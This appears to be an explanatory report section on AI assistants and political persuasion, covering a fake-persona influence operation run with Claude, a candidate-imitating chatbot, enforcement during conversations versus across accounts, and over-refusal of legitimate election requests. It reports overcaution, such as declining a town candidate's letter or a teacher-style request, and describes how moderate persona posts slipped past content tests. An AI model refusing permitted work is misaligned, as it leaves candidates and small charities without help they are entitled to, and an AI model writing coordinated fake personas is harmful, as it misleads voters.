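In spring 2025, Anthropic described a commercial operation that sold political influence to several clients. Its operators used Claude to write comments for more than 100 fake social media personas and to decide when each should like, share or comment on a post. The personas mostly promoted moderate views, and none of their posts went viral. Anthropic found the operation with automated classifiers and with tools that summarise patterns across many conversations. The accounts' behaviour revealed the operation, because a moderate comment about European politics would pass almost any content test.

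In the third case, a group supporting the presidential candidate Dean Phillips openly offered voters a chatbot that imitated him and said it was an AI, before the 2024 New Hampshire primary. The Washington Post reported in January 2024 that OpenAI had suspended the developer, a start-up called Delphi. OpenAI's rules at the time forbade political campaigning and impersonating people without their consent. The bot's public purpose was enough to show that it broke the rules, without any evidence that it had misled a voter.

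Only the Iranian case clearly involved tailoring messages to different political audiences, and none of these reports shows operators tailoring them to named individuals. The reports also cover only detected operations, so they can't show how common such uses are.

In its April update on the 2026 US midterms, Anthropic said it was using classifiers to detect violations and a team to investigate coordinated abuse. The update appeared more than six months before the vote, so it is evidence of preparation and can't show how much tailoring campaigns did. Spending on AI-made adverts wouldn't show that either, because a campaign can show one expensive AI-made video to every voter or have an assistant write 500 different letters for almost nothing.

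### One conversation and many accounts

Enforcement can happen during a conversation, when the model refuses a request, or later, when the company reviews an account's activity over time and warns or bans it. The information available for applying the four tests differs between the two.

| Test | What the assistant can see in one conversation | What the company may see across conversations and accounts |
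|---|---|---|
| Content | False claims, pressure, and omissions it knows about | Contradictory promises to different groups, or thousands of similar messages |
| Sender | What users say about themselves | Linked accounts, earlier violations, and warnings from other companies |
| Consent | The user's claim that the target agreed | Usually no more, unless the user contradicts it elsewhere |
| Vulnerability | Facts about the target that the user mentions, and how the draft uses them | A pattern of requests aimed at, for example, recently bereaved people |

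The assistant is better placed to deal with the recruiter's fear message because it can add the missing statistic before anyone reads the text. A company that noticed the pattern a month later would be too late for the first recipients. But the company can more easily catch a politician who promises higher welfare payments in one conversation and cuts in another.

Consent is the hardest of the four to check at either level, because the form the 19-year-old ticked is in the army's files. The company also doesn't normally see whether a user sent the message, or to how many people. If 99 charities used the same assistant to write to Olive Cooke, the company could find out only by matching her name across 99 customers' private conversations, which would be an invasion of privacy.

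Anthropic tries to limit that problem with Clio, a tool that turns conversations into general summaries of what people use Claude for. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that in about two thirds of the election-related conversations around the US vote, users asked Claude to explain or analyse politics. Summaries this general can show a sudden increase in campaign messages, but not that three of the messages contradict each other.

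People who run models on their own computers have no accounts to ban, so only the models' training can limit misuse, and users may be able to change that training.

### When the refused user is honest

Anthropic took about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide in 2024, including warnings and some bans for repeat offenders. Most of the violations it found involved political campaigning, which its policy then prohibited very broadly. Anthropic relaxed that policy in 2025, so some of the people it warned, who may have been volunteers wanting a leaflet, could probably make the same requests now without breaking any rule.

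In tests, refusals of legitimate requests are now rare. Opus 5 refused about one in 600 of the legitimate election prompts when run without the instructions that Anthropic adds on its website. The rate could be higher in real use, where requests are often less clear than test prompts.

The test also doesn't count a refusal as a mistake if the rule requires it. Suppose a first-time candidate for a town council asks ChatGPT for a letter to the parents on one street about a dangerous crossing. OpenAI's Model Spec treats this as political persuasion aimed at a group, so a grader would give ChatGPT full marks for declining to tailor the letter. The candidate would then have to spend an evening writing it or send everyone a vaguer one, while the sitting councillor may have a party office that writes such letters every week.

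A small charity has a similar problem if it asks an assistant to write an appeal to former factory workers. The assistant might interpret this as asking unemployed people for money and refuse, when the charity may be inviting them to a free advice session paid for by their former colleagues. A large charity could give the job to an agency, but a small one might have a single volunteer who writes all its letters.

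In a contrasting example from Anthropic's July card, a simulated user asked for tweets from fictional personas reacting to a debate. Opus 5 declined because the tweets could serve as templates for a fake grassroots campaign. Anthropic presents the refusal as an improvement. The worry is reasonable, but a teacher preparing a lesson on how different voters see the same debate might send the same request.

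The harm from a mistake depends on what the assistant does instead. If it offers the candidate a general letter about the crossing, or asks the charity what it is inviting people to, the candidate or charity loses a few minutes. A mistaken ban is worse because the candidate also loses help with budgets, speeches and translation. If the ban comes two weeks before the vote, an appeal may not be decided in time.
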